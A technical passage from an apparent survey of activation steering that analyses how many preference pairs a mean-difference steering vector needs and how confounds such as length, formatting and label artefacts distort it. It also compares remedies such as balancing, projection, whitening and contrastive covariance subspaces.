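where $T_{+}$ and $T_{-}$ are the total variances of the chosen and rejected activations, and $C$ is the total covariance between answers to the same prompt. Suppose each side has a total variance of 500, of which 300 comes from the prompt. Then $T$ = 500 + 500 − 600 = 400. With unrelated prompts on the two sides, $C$ is zero and $T$ is 1,000, so the same accuracy takes 2.5 times as many answers. The cosine at 100 answers per side falls from 0.71 to 0.53.

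The formula also assumes the pairs are independent. Some datasets rank several answers to each prompt, and seven ranked answers give 21 pairs. Those pairs share answers as well as a prompt, so they contain much less information than 21 pairs from separate prompts.

### Random label errors

Suppose a labeller swaps the two answers at random with probability $e$. A swap turns $\delta_i$ into $-\delta_i$, so the expected difference becomes

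$$(1-e)\,d + e\,(-d) = (1-2e)\,d$$

At a label error rate of $e$, the direction stays the same but its length is multiplied by $1-2e$. The noise hardly changes, because swapping a pair doesn't change the length of $\delta_i$. In the example, an error rate of 25% reduces $S$ from 4 to 1 but raises $T$ only from 400 to 403. The number of pairs needed grows by a factor of about $1/(1-2e)^2$, which is 1.6 at an error rate of 10%, 4 at 25% and 25 at 40%. At 50% the labels carry no information, so no number of pairs is enough.

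These factors are realistic for ordinary preference data. If two labellers make independent errors at rate $e$, they agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$, so $(1-2e)^2$ equals twice this probability minus one. The 63% agreement on HH-RLHF then implies an error rate of about 25%, which means almost four times as many pairs are needed as with perfect labels. Some of that disagreement, though, presumably reflects different tastes rather than mistakes.

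Labelling errors may also matter less than the formula suggests. Labellers are more likely to err when two answers are almost equally good, and such pairs probably contribute little to the average difference. The formula assumes that errors are equally common in clear and close pairs.

With a fixed labelling budget, labelling new pairs is better than repeating labels on the same pairs, provided that the extra prompts and answers cost little. If each labeller has an error rate of 25%, a majority vote of three independent labellers is wrong about 16% of the time. Three labels on each of 100 pairs are then worth about 47 perfectly labelled pairs, while single labels on 300 pairs are worth 75.

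All of this concerns random errors. More pairs do not remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers.

### Why LDA fails with few samples

LDA requires estimating a covariance matrix as well as two averages. For activations with 4,096 numbers, this matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With 100 pairs, there are 200 activations, which span at most 198 directions after each group's average is subtracted. The estimated variance is therefore zero in at least 3,898 directions. LDA in effect divides by the variance in each direction, so its formula is undefined for this sample.

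The usual workaround is a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the covariance in the directions with some observed variance and ignores the rest. *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives* (Bickel and Levina, 2004) proves that the worst-case error rate of LDA with a pseudo-inverse still approaches 50%, the same as guessing, as the number of dimensions grows relative to the number of samples. This holds even if the groups stay a fixed distance apart and the true covariance is well conditioned.

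The proof uses the simplest case, in which the true variance is the same in every direction. The 198 observed directions are then random with respect to $d$ and together capture only about 198/4,096, or 5%, of its squared length. If the two groups lie three standard deviations apart, the best possible classifier has an error rate of 6.7%. LDA with the pseudo-inverse would have an error rate of about 37% or more, even with the exact averages of both groups.

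Better covariance estimates alone do not solve the problem. Girard (2009), in *Fast rate of convergence in high dimensional linear discriminant analysis*, derived two lower bounds on the extra error for any sample smaller than the number of dimensions. One applies when only the covariance has to be estimated, and the other when only the averages do. For 200 activations of 4,096 numbers and groups one standard deviation apart, both bounds are about 8 percentage points, on top of the unavoidable error of 31%.

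### Noise in the simpler rule

An obvious simplification is to ignore the correlations. The independence rule, also called naive Bayes, divides each number in the mean difference by that number's variance and leaves out the rest of the covariance matrix. Bickel and Levina showed that it can do much better than LDA when dimensions outnumber samples. For groups at least $c$ standard deviations apart, its worst-case error approaches

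$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{K}}{1+K}\,c\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function from earlier and $K$ is a limit on the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. With no correlations, $K = 1$ and the rule is optimal. At three standard deviations, the worst-case error is 6.7% for $K = 1$, 19% for $K = 10$ and 38% for $K = 100$.

This result depends on Bickel and Levina's strong assumption that the later coordinates of each average are small in a known way. Their estimator shrinks those coordinates towards zero, but the coordinates of an activation have no such order.

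*High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* (Fan and Fan, 2008) examines what happens without that assumption. The error in each coordinate of an average may be small, but the errors add up over thousands of coordinates. Unless the groups are very far apart, even the independence rule can be no better than guessing.

If the variances are known, equal and uncorrelated, the independence rule is just the plain mean difference with a threshold halfway between the groups. For groups of equal size, Fan and Fan's error formula then reduces to

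$$\text{error} \approx 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{S}}{2}\,\cos\theta\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the estimated and true directions, and $\cos\theta$ follows the sampling formula above. For groups three standard deviations apart in 4,096 dimensions, $S$ is 9 and $T$ is 2 × 4,096 = 8,192, assuming no benefit from matched prompts.

| Pairs | Cosine | Share of answers misclassified |
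|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 44% |
| 100 | 0.31 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.96 | 8% |

The failure of LDA matters little for steering alone, because the mean difference is usually the better steering vector. Noise in the averages still affects steering, because the same cosine determines how much of the push is in the intended direction.

Fan and Fan's remedy is to discard most coordinates and keep those where the groups differ most clearly. Fan and Lv (2009), in *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space*, explain that a useful coordinate adds signal but every coordinate adds noise, so past some point more coordinates make the classifier worse. Girard proves that when only a few coordinates matter, the extra error of a similar selection method grows only with the logarithm of the number of dimensions.

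Selecting coordinates probably doesn't work on raw activations, because a behaviour's direction may depend slightly on thousands of them rather than heavily on a few. Sparse autoencoder features, which DSPA uses, are better suited to it because few are active at once.

### From LDA to the mean difference

Regularisation, which produced Sadeghi and Becker's range of directions, uses some of the covariance without trusting all of it. Baek (2022), in *Sequential Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions Using Individual Discriminant Functions*, presents it as a remedy for an estimated covariance $\hat\Sigma$ that has no inverse. Multiplying the weights by the penalty $\lambda$ shows why they approach the mean difference as the penalty grows:

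$$\lambda\,(\hat\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\hat d = \left(I + \frac{\hat\Sigma}{\lambda}\right)^{-1}\hat d$$

When $\lambda$ is large, the term $\hat\Sigma/\lambda$ vanishes and leaves $\hat d$. A large penalty therefore removes the effect of errors in the covariance, but not of errors in $\hat d$.

Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, calculated the error rate of regularised discriminant analysis when the numbers of dimensions and samples grow in a fixed proportion. Their formulas recover the known results for LDA as the penalty $\lambda$ goes to zero and for naive Bayes as $\lambda$ goes to infinity. They assume that every coordinate has a small, random effect, which is the opposite of Fan and Fan's assumption and probably closer to how raw activations behave. Under this assumption, a mild penalty sometimes works very well.

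The best penalty depends on the whole pattern of variances. Dobriban and Wager compared two covariance matrices with similar ratios between their largest and smallest eigenvalues, and set the distance between groups so that the best possible classifier would have a 1% error rate in either case. One problem was still far harder than the other. It is therefore hard to predict from a simple summary of the activations how many pairs a regularised classifier will need. Testing several penalties on held-out pairs is more reliable.

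### Measured stability

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, measured how such directions change from sample to sample. A concept activation vector separates examples of a concept, such as pictures of stripes, from randomly chosen examples. For the mean-difference version, they prove that the total variance is

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_z)}{N}$$

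where $N$ is the number of random examples and $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_z)$ is their total variance. This matches $T/n$, except that only the random examples vary and the concept examples stay fixed. As $N$ grows, the vector settles down, but any error from having too few concept examples remains. In preference data both sides grow together, so this problem doesn't arise.

The experiments covered images, tables, text and image-text combinations, with between 10 and 300 random examples. Wenkmann and Garreau computed 50 vectors at each size and found that their variance fell roughly as $1/N$ throughout, including in SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Adding more concept examples also made the vectors more stable. The mean difference followed the $1/N$ curve most closely and, on the tabular data, gave the most stable vectors for a given amount of computing time.

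Logistic regression matched the theory less closely. For one layer of the image-and-text model CLIP, the fitted curve for the variance was $6.72/N + 0.079$. The theory predicts no constant term, but beyond about 85 examples that term makes up most of the variance on the curve. The $1/N$ rate alone also doesn't determine how many examples are needed, because the multiplier of $1/N$ changes with the layer and the method.

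Test results can still vary when the direction is stable. Wenkmann and Garreau also tracked the share of inputs for which moving along the concept vector would raise a model's score for a class. The variance of this share often stopped falling, because some inputs' sensitivity to the concept was close to zero and kept switching sign. Steering tests that count how many answers change could have the same problem if many answers are borderline.

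Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ICON2*, report much more stable directions. They create preference data by steering a model towards a quality to write the chosen answer and away from it to write the rejected one. To find each direction, they give the model the same instruction with two opposite system prompts, such as "You are an honest assistant" and "You are a dishonest assistant", and compare the activations at the last token. To test stability, they compared directions from different sets of instructions with the direction from the full Alpaca dataset.

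| Instructions used | Average cosine with the full Alpaca direction |
|---|---|
| 1,000 from Alpaca | 0.9987 |
| 10,000 from Alpaca | 0.9996 |
| ShareGPT | 0.9998 |
| UltraChat | 0.9998 |

The small differences had almost no practical effect. After adjusting for length, models trained on preference data made with the 1,000-example directions won 17.88% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 18.01% for directions from the full set.

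We can infer little about ordinary preference pairs from these figures. Every comparison uses the same two system prompts, so the difference in activations is nearly the same each time. If we treat the full-set direction as exact, the sampling formula gives a $T/S$ of roughly 3 to 10, far below the 100 in the worked example. Directions from two entirely different datasets were even closer to the Alpaca direction than those from random subsets of Alpaca, which suggests that the instructions hardly matter. Each preference pair differs in its own way, so $T/S$ is likely to be much higher for preference data.

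Chen and colleagues also use the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which they vary most, instead of their average. The two directions are close when the differences are nearly equal and their average isn't subtracted before the component is calculated, but they could differ more when the pairs are more varied.

### Choosing among layers and positions

Small samples are especially risky when a direction is tested on the same pairs used to compute it. Suppose the labels are random, so that $d = 0$, and the differences vary equally in all 4,096 dimensions. A direction computed from 100 pairs would still rank practically all of those pairs correctly, because each pair's difference is part of the average and pulls it slightly toward itself. It would rank new pairs correctly only half the time. If the variance were concentrated in about 100 dimensions, the direction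 would still rank about 84% of the original 100 pairs correctly.

Trying many candidates adds a further bias. Fan and Lv illustrate the general problem by simulating 50 observations of 1,000 unrelated variables. The strongest correlation between one variable and any of the others is typically above 0.4, although every true correlation is zero.

The same happens with steering benchmarks. Suppose every candidate direction has a true success rate of 70%, and a researcher tests each on 100 questions. Each measured rate then has a standard error of 4.6 points. The best of 10 independent candidates would score about 7 points above its true rate, and the best of 95 about 11 points above. Neighbouring layers give similar directions, so the real bias is smaller, but it can still be as large as the improvement under study.

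The safe procedure is to compute the candidate directions on one set of pairs, choose among them on another, and measure the result on a third. With only 100 pairs, this split makes the direction less accurate. In the worked example, computing it from 60 pairs instead of 100 lowers its cosine from 0.71 to 0.61. After choosing the layer and position, a researcher can recompute the direction from all 80 pairs outside the test set, which raises the cosine to 0.67. Judging candidates by the text the model produces when they are applied avoids most of this loss, because it needs new prompts but no labelled pairs.

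## Confounds in preference pairs

Adding more pairs reduces random sampling error but does not remove a systematic difference between chosen and rejected answers. If the chosen answers are both longer and more candid, the mean difference will reflect both length and candour, however many pairs are used.

### The mean difference as a sum

Suppose that each property of an answer adds its own vector $v_k$ to the activation when the answer has that property, and adds nothing otherwise. Let $p_k^{+}$ and $p_k^{-}$ be the shares of chosen and rejected answers that have property $k$. The property contributes $p_k^{+}v_k$ to the average chosen activation and $p_k^{-}v_k$ to the average rejected one, so

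$$d = \sum_k \left(p_k^{+} - p_k^{-}\right) v_k$$

Each property contributes its own direction, multiplied by the difference in how often the property appears on the two sides. A property that is equally common on both sides drops out. The formula is a special case of the superposition model described earlier, with every feature either present or absent. It assumes that the contributions add up, which is probably only roughly true of real models.

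Take candour as the target behaviour, and suppose that the directions for candour and length are perpendicular and each have length 1. Chosen answers are candid 30 points more often than rejected ones, and long 40 points more often. Then

$$d = 0.3\,v_{\text{candour}} + 0.4\,v_{\text{length}}, \qquad \lVert d\rVert = \sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$$

The cosine of $d$ is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 with candour and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 with length, so $d$ represents length better than candour. A million pairs from the same source would give the same two cosines. Sampling error weakens the alignment with candour further. If a small sample gives a direction with a cosine of 0.71 with $d$, its cosine with candour is only about 0.43. Steering along $d$ far enough to move an activation one unit towards candour also moves it 1.33 units towards length. Belrose's theorem does not rule out this confound, because it applies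 equally to predictors that rely on length.

The lengths of the vectors matter as well as the frequencies. If the model represented response length with a vector three times as long, the cosine with candour would fall to 0.24. Many small confounds can lower the cosine as much as a large one. If response length did not differ but 20 other perpendicular properties each differed by 10 points, the cosine would be 0.56. Someone who checked those properties one at a time might dismiss each as minor.

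### What differs between chosen and rejected answers

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) treats length, agreeable tone and sycophancy as shortcuts, which are properties that correlate with the "chosen" label in the training data but aren't what people wanted. Length is the best studied. Topic can also become a shortcut, for example when a model learns to associate any mention of food with positive sentiment. A reward model that relies on a shortcut ranks pairs like those in its training data well, but does much worse when the shortcut no longer correlates with the label.

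Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, use sparse autoencoders to find the relevant properties in the text of the answers, whereas that approach starts from a list of suspected ones. They separate the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that its annotators express. A property contributes to the sum above only if the two answers in a pair differ in it and the labels tend to favour one side of that difference. Across the paper's seven datasets, a small number of interpretable features account for most of the preference signal. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, reports that 5 to 10 features account for much of the signal in six datasets. One of these features is a multi-paragraph answer with headers, which concerns formatting more than substance. This agrees with the DSPA results, where most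 of the features that preference data marked for suppression concerned how an answer was expressed.

The two responses in a pair can also differ in whether they refuse the request. Movva and colleagues found that users of LMArena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Using such votes as labels can make a model less cautious even if the developer only wants it to be more helpful. When the researchers relabelled the harmful examples, safety improved by 37% with no loss in general performance.

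However, even length, the best-known confound, is absent from some datasets. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) checked for it in Community Alignment, a dataset from 15,000 people in five countries. The answer with more words won 50.83% of 66,540 pairs, and the answer with more characters won 49.58%. If each pair is treated as one long and one short answer, these figures correspond to frequency differences of about 1.7 and −0.8 percentage points, compared with 40 in the example. Correcting for length in this dataset would therefore gain almost nothing.

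An average can also hide strong preferences. If half of the annotators like a property and the other half dislike it equally, its frequency difference is zero and it is absent from $d$. The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. Movva and colleagues predicted preferences in Community Alignment better when they gave each annotator separate weights on subjective features. Eldagla and colleagues fitted a shared direction plus a personal adjustment for each user, and found that removing the adjustments changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Their method recovered personal preferences that they had planted in artificial data, but it may miss preferences that are weaker or take another form.

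### Confounds from software and from the writer

Formatting code can introduce confounds that are absent from the original data. Eldagla and colleagues found one in the public code for LoRe, an earlier method for personalised reward models. The code passed each chosen answer to the chat template as plain text but each rejected answer as a list, so the template printed brackets, quotation marks and commas around the rejected side. A model could then identify the chosen answer from the punctuation alone. Held-out accuracy fell from about 0.98 to about 0.59 when the researchers formatted both sides the same way. The held-out pairs had not exposed the mistake because they contained the same brackets. These added brackets appear in every rejected answer and no chosen answer, so their frequency difference in the sum is 100 percentage points, the largest possible.

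The model that writes a contrast set is another source of confounds. Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write texts for six concepts from identical prompts, then computed a mean-difference direction from each model's texts. They also split each set in half to measure the sampling error.

| Concept | Cosine between the two writers' directions | Cosine between halves, one value per writer |
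|---|---|---|
| Repetition | −0.248 | 0.850 and 0.945 |
| Confidence | 0.758 | 0.972 and 0.952 |
| Fluency | 0.775 | 0.971 and 0.942 |
| Diversity | 0.831 | 0.956 and 0.986 |
| Formatting | 0.930 | 0.990 and 0.981 |
| Creativity | 0.953 | 0.961 and 0.981 |

Directions from the two halves of one writer's set have an average cosine of about 0.95. By the sampling formula, two full sets with the same true direction would then have a cosine of about 0.97, but the average cosine between writers is 0.667. More text from either writer would not close this gap. For repetition, the cosine between writers is negative, although both sets looked correct on inspection. Presumably each writer also changes other things when asked for repetition, and these differ between writers. A split-half test cannot detect this, because both halves come from the same writer.

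Directions with different names can also be nearly identical. In an earlier set of 11 concepts, the directions for "safety" and "values" had a cosine similarity of 0.98, perhaps because both sets of text contrasted good answers with bad ones in general.

### Correct answers that share a label

Even a contrast between correct and incorrect answers can be confounded when most of the correct answers share a label. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied a small Llama model that had to decide whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model answered "entailment" every time, so it missed all 4,957 contradictions. It correctly inferred from "Alice is a friend of Bob" that Bob is a friend of Alice, but it also inferred from "Alice is married to Bob" that Alice is married to Alice.

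In one experiment, researchers computed a steering vector from the difference between a model's successes and its failures. All the successes were entailments and all the failures were contradictions, so the difference could reflect the label as well as sound reasoning. When they added the vector only to questions of the kind the model had failed, accuracy rose from zero to 100%. On kinds of question that the model already answered well, the same vector cut accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model misclassified 298 of 500 true entailments as contradictions.

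Further tests suggest that the vector only changed the label. Adding a constant to the score of the word "contradiction" gave the same accuracies as the vector on the original task and on three other benchmarks. The vector had its full effect when added only at the token where the model writes its label, and no effect when added only during the written reasoning. The failure also occurred without averaging, as the first principal component of the activations did nearly as much damage, lowering accuracy to 44.2%.

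Some details of the paper are hard to reconcile. It states that no steering strength fixed the contradictions without spoiling the entailments, yet one of its tables shows perfect accuracy on the full task at strengths from 0.25 to 1. A vector computed as successes minus failures should also point towards "entailment", but adding it produced "contradiction". Steering clearly did damage at the chosen strength of 1.5, but it is unclear whether a lower strength would have avoided it.

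In a control, a vector computed from randomly shuffled success and failure labels also switched the answers to "contradiction". Random labels should give an average difference of zero, so the vector should be only noise. But if late-layer activations vary mostly along the axis that separates the two output labels, the noise will lie mostly along that axis too, and rescaling it to a fixed length can make it strong enough to change the answers. Any comparison with shuffled labels should therefore include the vector's length before rescaling.

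Ordinary preference data can contain a milder version of this problem. Suppose each pair consists of a correct, chosen answer and an incorrect, rejected answer to a yes-or-no question, and the correct answer is "no" 80% of the time. Then 80% of chosen answers are "no", compared with 20% of rejected ones, so a direction meant to capture accuracy will also capture a preference for "no".

### Minimal pairs

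The most direct remedy is to write pairs that differ only in the target. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (Ekin and Gandelsman, 2026) gives an example from image generation, where it steers the representation of the prompt. Pairs such as "a young woman" and "an old man" gave a direction for age that also changed gender. Every such pair goes from young to old and from woman to man, so if the age and gender directions were perpendicular and equal in length, each would have a cosine of 0.71 with the resulting direction. The edit was cleaner when both sides said "person" and activations were averaged over only the words for age. The paper shows this in example images without measuring it, and it changed the wording and the averaging together, so the contribution of each is unclear.

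In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) built 100 minimal pairs for each of eight concepts. For text they filled a template, as in "a person is happy" and "a person is sad". For images they had a model edit one picture in two opposite ways while keeping the subject, pose, framing and background. They checked every image pair by hand and redid the fewer than 5% that failed. Minimal pairs are harder to make for images than for text, but many of the vectors worked across both. In UniAR, one of the three models they tested, vectors from text had on average 84% as much effect on images as vectors from images.

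Because the vector also makes pictures happier, it must contain more than the words "happy" and "sad", which are a possible confound because they differ in every pair. Closely matched pairs do not guarantee a usable vector, though. The direction for left and right failed in most settings, even though its pairs were matched as closely as the others.

When a behaviour involves a whole answer, a minimal pair may not exist. Replacing "happy" with "sad" is easy, but removing the flattery from a gushing answer about a poem usually shortens it and changes its tone. Padding the plain answer to the same length would add something else, such as detail or repetition. If a language model rewrites the answers, its own habits enter the pairs, as the results for the two writers suggest. Minimal pairs are also new data, so an existing preference dataset supplies little more than the prompts.

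### Balancing the pairs

Balancing keeps the existing answers but selects or weights the pairs so that the confound is equally common on both sides. In the candour example, suppose every pair has one long answer and one short one, and the long answer wins 70% of the time. Of 100 pairs, one could keep the 30 in which the short answer won and 30 of the other 70. This reduces the frequency difference for length to zero but discards 40 pairs. Keeping all 100 and giving more weight to those in which the short answer won wastes less data. If the pairs are otherwise equally noisy, the result is as precise as one from about 84 equally weighted pairs.

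Balancing several properties in the sum requires only that each property be equally common on both sides, not every combination of properties. Ten properties therefore give ten conditions, but each extra condition tends to make the weights more uneven, which reduces the effective sample size.

Balancing works only for properties that someone has thought to measure, and only when the data contain counterexamples. The LoRe code put brackets on every rejected answer and no chosen one, so no selection of pairs could have removed this difference. Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing successes and failures by label but do not test it, and it would have been impossible in their main case because the model had no successes on contradictions.

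### Projecting out a known confound

Where counterexamples are scarce, one can estimate the confound's direction separately and subtract it from the steering vector. If $u$ is a unit vector for length, perhaps from a comparison of long and short answers, the corrected vector is

$$d' = d - (d\cdot u)\,u$$

This changes the steering vector once, before use, whereas projecting a direction out of activations changes every activation as the model runs. In the original example, changing the vector removes $0.4\,v_{\text{length}}$ and leaves exactly $0.3\,v_{\text{candour}}$.

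The result is less clean if the two directions overlap. Suppose candour moves activations along (0.8, 0.6) and length moves them along (0, 1). With the same frequencies, $d$ is (0.24, 0.58), and projecting out length leaves (0.24, 0), which points along (1, 0). But

$$(1, 0) = 1.25\,(0.8,\,0.6) - 0.75\,(0,\,1)$$

so adding the corrected vector moves an activation to where a more candid but shorter answer would lie. Balancing does not have this drawback. With no difference in length, $d$ would be 0.3 × (0.8, 0.6), which is exactly the candour direction.

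A contaminated estimate of the confound causes another problem. If the candour and length directions are again perpendicular, but long answers in the comparison set are also more candid, the estimated length direction might be $v_{\text{length}} + 0.5\,v_{\text{candour}}$. Projecting it out of $d$ leaves $0.08\,v_{\text{candour}} - 0.04\,v_{\text{length}}$. The cosine with candour rises from 0.6 to 0.89, but the vector's norm falls to less than a fifth of its original value. The sampling error hardly shrinks, so matching the original relative precision would take about 31 times as many pairs.

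Ye and colleagues developed a related correction for shortcuts in reward models. One part of it penalises correlation between the reward and a measured property, such as length, during training. For a linear reward $w \cdot a$, that correlation is zero exactly when $w$ is perpendicular to the direction in which activations shift, on average, as length increases. The method can penalise several shortcuts together, but someone has to name and measure each one.

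### Whitening

Whitening needs no list of confounds. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, start from the fact that a linear probe usually has a penalty on large weights. If a property varies widely, a small weight on it changes the score a lot, so the penalty favours using that property. Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance along the $k$-th axis of the data and $c_k$ the probe's weight on that axis after rescaling it to variance one. The ordinary penalty is then proportional to

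$$\sum_k \frac{c_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

The penalty on the probe is smaller for axes with high variance. Whitening the activations before fitting the probe changes the penalty to $\sum_k c_k^2$, which weights all axes equally.

Whitening helps when the confound has high variance and the target does not. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird, it raised accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background by 13.5 percentage points. It also helped classify hair colour in celebrity photographs, where gender was the confound. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which negation words tend to accompany contradictions. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature, and that the probe may need it for the task anyway. In preference data, length may well vary enough for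 whitening to help, but a subtle difference in tone may not.

In one of their simulations, a genuine feature takes values near 1 or −1 depending on the label. A spurious feature takes values near 5 or −5 and has the same sign as the genuine one 90% of the time. The mean difference points along (1, 4), so its cosine with the genuine feature is only 0.24. By their theorem, a probe fitted after whitening has weights of about 0.97 on the genuine feature and 0.004 on the spurious one, so it almost ignores the confound.

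Those weights would also make a good steering vector in the simulation, because the two features lie on separate axes and vary independently within each group, but they would not with the overlapping directions for candour and length. A probe that detects candour but is insensitive to length needs weights perpendicular to (0, 1), and so along (1, 0). Adding them pushes towards candour but also away from length, as adding the projected vector does. More generally, the whitened probe's weights are in effect the LDA direction, which is often the wrong vector to add.

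The probe also puts some weight on coordinates that contain only noise. In the theorem, this weight grows without limit as the number of these coordinates falls towards the number of examples. Holstege and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by adjusting the estimated variances before whitening. A classifier may still work with such weights, but a steering vector adds them to every activation.

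### Contrastive subspaces

Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), from Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, uses covariance to filter the mean difference instead of replacing it with a probe's weights. It needs texts for several concepts besides the target. For each concept $c$ it computes the average activation $\mu_c$, then averages these to get a grand mean $\mu_G$. The starting vector for target $t$ is $\delta_t = \mu_t - \mu_G$. The scatter of a concept around the grand mean is

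$$S_c = \Sigma_c + \delta_c\delta_c^\top$$

where $\Sigma_c$ is its within-class covariance. CCS subtracts the other concepts' average scatter $\bar S$, multiplied by a weight $r$, from the target's:

$$A_t = S_t - r\,\bar S$$

It projects $\delta_t$ onto the $k$ leading eigenvectors of $A_t$, the directions in which the target's scatter most exceeds the weighted scatter of the others.

In an invented example, the first number in an activation represents the target concept and the second represents topic. The target texts average $\delta_t$ = (3, 4), with variances of 1 and 2 around that point, so the uncorrected vector has a cosine of 0.8 with topic. The other concepts cover many topics and have a scatter of 2 along the first axis and 25 along the second. If CCS keeps one direction, the cosine with topic falls to 0.48 at $r = 1$ and 0.05 at $r = 10$. But if the other concepts hardly varied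 in topic and had a scatter of 2 on both axes, the cosine would be 0.81 at every $r$. CCS can remove a confound only if the other texts vary along it, because otherwise the confound is indistinguishable from the target concept.

Xenos and colleagues tested the method on training data deliberately skewed towards one topic. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark in which models must work concepts such as fishing or islands into answers to unrelated instructions. AxBench scores each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. They grouped the instructions into five topics and built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other took about 90% of its examples from one topic. The table compares the vector $\delta_t$ without projection, the same vector with the known topic direction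 removed, and CCS, which had no topic labels.

| | Score, natural mix | Score, skewed topic | Cosine with topic, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected vector | 0.565 | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| Known topic removed | – | 0.583 | 0 |
| CCS | about 0.62 | 0.543 | 0.071 |

The uncorrected vector lost 46% of its score. Its cosine with topic was 0.849, so its cosine with any direction perpendicular to topic can be at most 0.53. CCS lost 12%. Using topic labels to project out the confound worked slightly better here, but it required someone to know that topic was a confound.

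In the main experiments, CCS scored higher than six other activation methods in all 12 combinations of four benchmarks and three models. On AxBench with Gemma 2 9B, CCS scored 0.84, the best competing method 0.53 and the ordinary mean difference 0.48. A written instruction scored higher, at 1.03, though CCS beat instructions on truthfulness, personality and emotion. Tuning explains only part of the lead, because CCS with one fixed setting of $k$ and $r$ still beat every competing activation method in 10 of the 12 combinations. In a blind study with 23 people and 296 answers, CCS averaged 1.01 and the next best method 0.50.

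CCS also kept its advantage in long conversations. The share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 93% at the start to 80% after 20 turns for CCS, from 91% to 71% for written instructions, and from 36% to 10% for the ordinary mean difference. CCS did less well against other methods when quality requirements were strict. With the strictest threshold on the personality benchmark, CCS raised scores by 17% and a competing method raised them by 25%, although the competing method had no acceptable setting for one trait in one model.

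Only the planted-topic test shows directly that CCS removes a confound. In the other experiments, reducing thousands of dimensions to at most 32 may also have removed sampling noise. For 7 of the 36 combinations of model and personality trait or emotion, tuning set $r$ to zero. In those cases, the other concepts still contribute to the grand mean, but their scatter doesn't affect which directions CCS keeps. On AxBench, adding 5 to 10 other concepts brought most of the benefit, and 50 did worse than 20. Xenos and colleagues warn that scatter estimates become unreliable when each concept has few examples.

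A preference dataset on its own has only two groups, chosen and rejected. The grand mean then lies halfway between their averages, so $\delta_t$ is $d/2$ for one group and $-d/2$ for the other, and both have the same $\delta\delta^\top$. At $r = 1$ these terms cancel:

$$A_t = \Sigma_{+} - \Sigma_{-}$$

The choice of subspace then depends only on how the spreads of the two groups differ, and a larger $r$ penalises the mean difference, including the target. Yet the fixed setting, $r = 1$, did well on the truthfulness benchmark, which seems to have only truthful and untruthful texts. On Gemma it scored 89.3 out of 100, compared with 84.8 for the ordinary mean difference. Something other than a comparison with unrelated concepts must explain that gain. Removing length or tone from a preference direction, as CCS removed the planted topic, would require additional contrast sets in which length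 and tone vary widely.

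## Adding the direction to change behaviour

A direction free of confounds is still useful for steering only if adding it changes what the model writes. The intervention is a single addition:

$$h \;\to\; h + \alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength, as before, and $v$ can be any steering vector, not only the mean difference. Researchers usually add the same $\alpha v$ at every token the model generates, and sometimes at the prompt tokens too. The altered activations of earlier tokens then also affect later ones. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found little difference between steering only the answer and steering both the question and the answer.

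### What the strength does

Let $f(h)$ be the log-odds that the model continues with a flattering answer instead of a plain one, and let $g(h)$ be its gradient, which records how $f$ responds to small changes in the activation. For small strengths,

$$f(h + \alpha v) \approx f(h) + \alpha\, g(h)\cdot v$$

At small strengths, doubling $\alpha$ doubles the effect, and a negative $\alpha$ reverses it. This fails at larger strengths, partly because most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer uses it, so adding a long steering vector shrinks everything else. If $v$ is perpendicular to $h$ and $\alpha v$ is $a$ times as long as $h$, the original content shrinks to $1/\sqrt{1+a^2}$ of its former size, which is 98% for $a = 0.2$, 71% for $a = 1$ and 32% for $a = 3$. That content includes the topic and the grammar of the sentence so far, which is probably why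 heavily steered text goes off topic and then repeats itself. The PALRS models, whose strengths use the same scale as $a$, all showed signs of oversteering by 1.0.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of eight steering methods in their benchmark paper, *AXBENCH*. With every method, stronger steering made answers less relevant to the instruction. As the strength rose, the target concept became more prominent and then less prominent at earlier layers, but mostly kept gaining prominence at later layers. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) found the same trade-off in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, which tested steering on summaries of news, dialogues and scientific papers. Steering controlled properties such as sentiment and readability, but high strengths made the summaries worse.

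### Why one shift does not suit every input

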